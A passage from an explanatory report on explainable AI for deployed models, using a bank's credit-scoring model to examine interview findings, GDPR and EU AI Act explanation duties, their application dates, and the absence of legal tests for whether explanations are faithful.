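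The researchers then interviewed three people who maintained or supported the model. The interviewees' work included finding wrong predictions and choosing files to add to the training data, so they had more reason to ask why the model had given an answer. All three said the tool should show the model's confidence. As in the 2019 interviews, explanations suited the people who looked after the model better than those who used its output.

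The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, while the analysts tended to agree with the model. If the maintainer treats those decisions as correct answers when retraining the model, some of its mistakes could end up in the training data.

Zytek, Wang and colleagues later reached similar conclusions in *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (2023). They recommend working with people who can mediate between developers and experts, using displays that are easy to change, and continuing to measure the effects after release. A bank that followed this advice would record how often its loan officers open an explanation and whether they then reject more of the model's mistakes.

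For *Survey Perspective* (2025), researchers asked security analysts about AI alerts and had them assess explanations on mock dashboards. The analysts complained about false alarms and a lack of context. Mock dashboards are an easy way to discover such complaints, but they would not have predicted the result at Sandia, where researchers studied whether busy analysts would open an explanation at all.

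### The existing right to an explanation in the EU

Companies have had little practical reason to show explanations to the people affected by their models, but the law can require them to. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A company may be able to meet this duty by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, but not by handing over a complex formula or a detailed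 description of every step in the calculation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

The requirement to explain the principles "actually applied" comes close to requiring faithfulness. Explanation A would not meet it, because the credit formula does not use debt. The court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which anyone with access to the model can test. For example, the bank could tell the applicant who scored 0.9 that an unlisted postcode would have lowered the score to 0.3, and an auditor could confirm this by running the model.

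A true counterfactual can still leave out the most important factor. The bank could truthfully say that a low income would have reduced the score to 0.7, without mentioning postcode. The ruling does not prescribe a method for choosing which changes to report, so an auditor should also test changes the bank does not mention.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act has further requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Three of its articles concern explanations.

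Article 13 covers information that the system's provider gives to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If a software company sold the credit model to the bank, the software company would have this duty.

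Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the staff who oversee a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it when necessary. Adding explanations to the loan officers' screen might not achieve this, because in several experiments explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice. The bank would have better evidence of effective oversight if it measured how often officers rejected the model's mistakes.

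Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that affects them and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right applies even if a human made the final decision, whereas the GDPR's article on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means.

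It is unclear how much Article 86 requires the bank to reveal about the model. The bank could reply that software calculated a score and a loan officer refused the application because the score was too low. This reply describes the system's role and, on a narrow reading, the main elements of the decision. On a broader reading, the main reasons for the score are also main elements, so the bank would have to mention postcode. The broader reading is more useful to applicants, who can't correct or challenge a factor they don't know about.

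### Which duties apply now

These duties do not all apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), most requirements for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

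| Duty | Who receives the information | When it applies to credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR right to information | The person subject to an automated decision | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The bank, as deployer | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee the system | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by the decision | Unclear until 2 December 2027 |

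It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply because of how lawmakers wrote the postponement. The amended Article 113 sets a general starting date of 2 August 2026 and postpones most of Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so applicants could argue that they already have this right. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining these systems are in the postponed part, so a bank could argue that nobody can use Article 86 against it before December 2027. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

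Some existing systems may escape the high-risk rules for much longer. Legal 500 points out that the rules will cover a system already on the market or in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduced its credit model in November 2027 could then keep using it without complying with Articles 13 and 14, as long as it made no such change. The GDPR would still apply to its automated decisions.

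### Evidence and standards for compliance

The Lund review, *The role of explainability throughout the MLOps lifecycle*, compared published research with the AI Act and found little that companies could readily use for compliance. It considered whether researchers' designs could support compliance in the future, not whether any company complies with the law. Many of the papers are older than the Act.

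Few researchers store explanations for later audits, yet a company could need one to answer an ordinary complaint. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant in February, retrains its model in March and receives a complaint in June. An explanation from the new model might give different reasons from those behind the refusal. The bank would need to have kept the February model and the applicant's data, or at least a tested explanation made at the time of the refusal.

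Technical standards are meant to give companies more detailed instructions. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them. But Legal 500 warns that the new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes methods for explaining AI systems and matches them to the aims of different groups, such as developers, users and policymakers. It also covers which methods suit each stage of a system's life cycle. It could help the bank with the early planning that *XAIR* recommends, but it is voluntary guidance, and its stated scope does not include a minimum score for faithfulness.

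The GDPR and the three articles of the AI Act do not set a test for whether explanations are faithful. Neither does SR 11-7, the US guidance on model risk for banks that interviewees mentioned to Bhatt and colleagues. Banks that follow it check that a model's design is sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with real outcomes. Some interviewees wanted to use explanations for the first check. But all three checks concern the model, so a bank could complete them without finding out whether its explanations were faithful.

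A single legal minimum score for faithfulness would be hard to justify at present. Established metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and companies could choose the explanation method that scored best on the official metric. A more practical rule would require a company to state exactly what it claims each explanation shows, and to keep the model and data that an auditor needs to test that claim.
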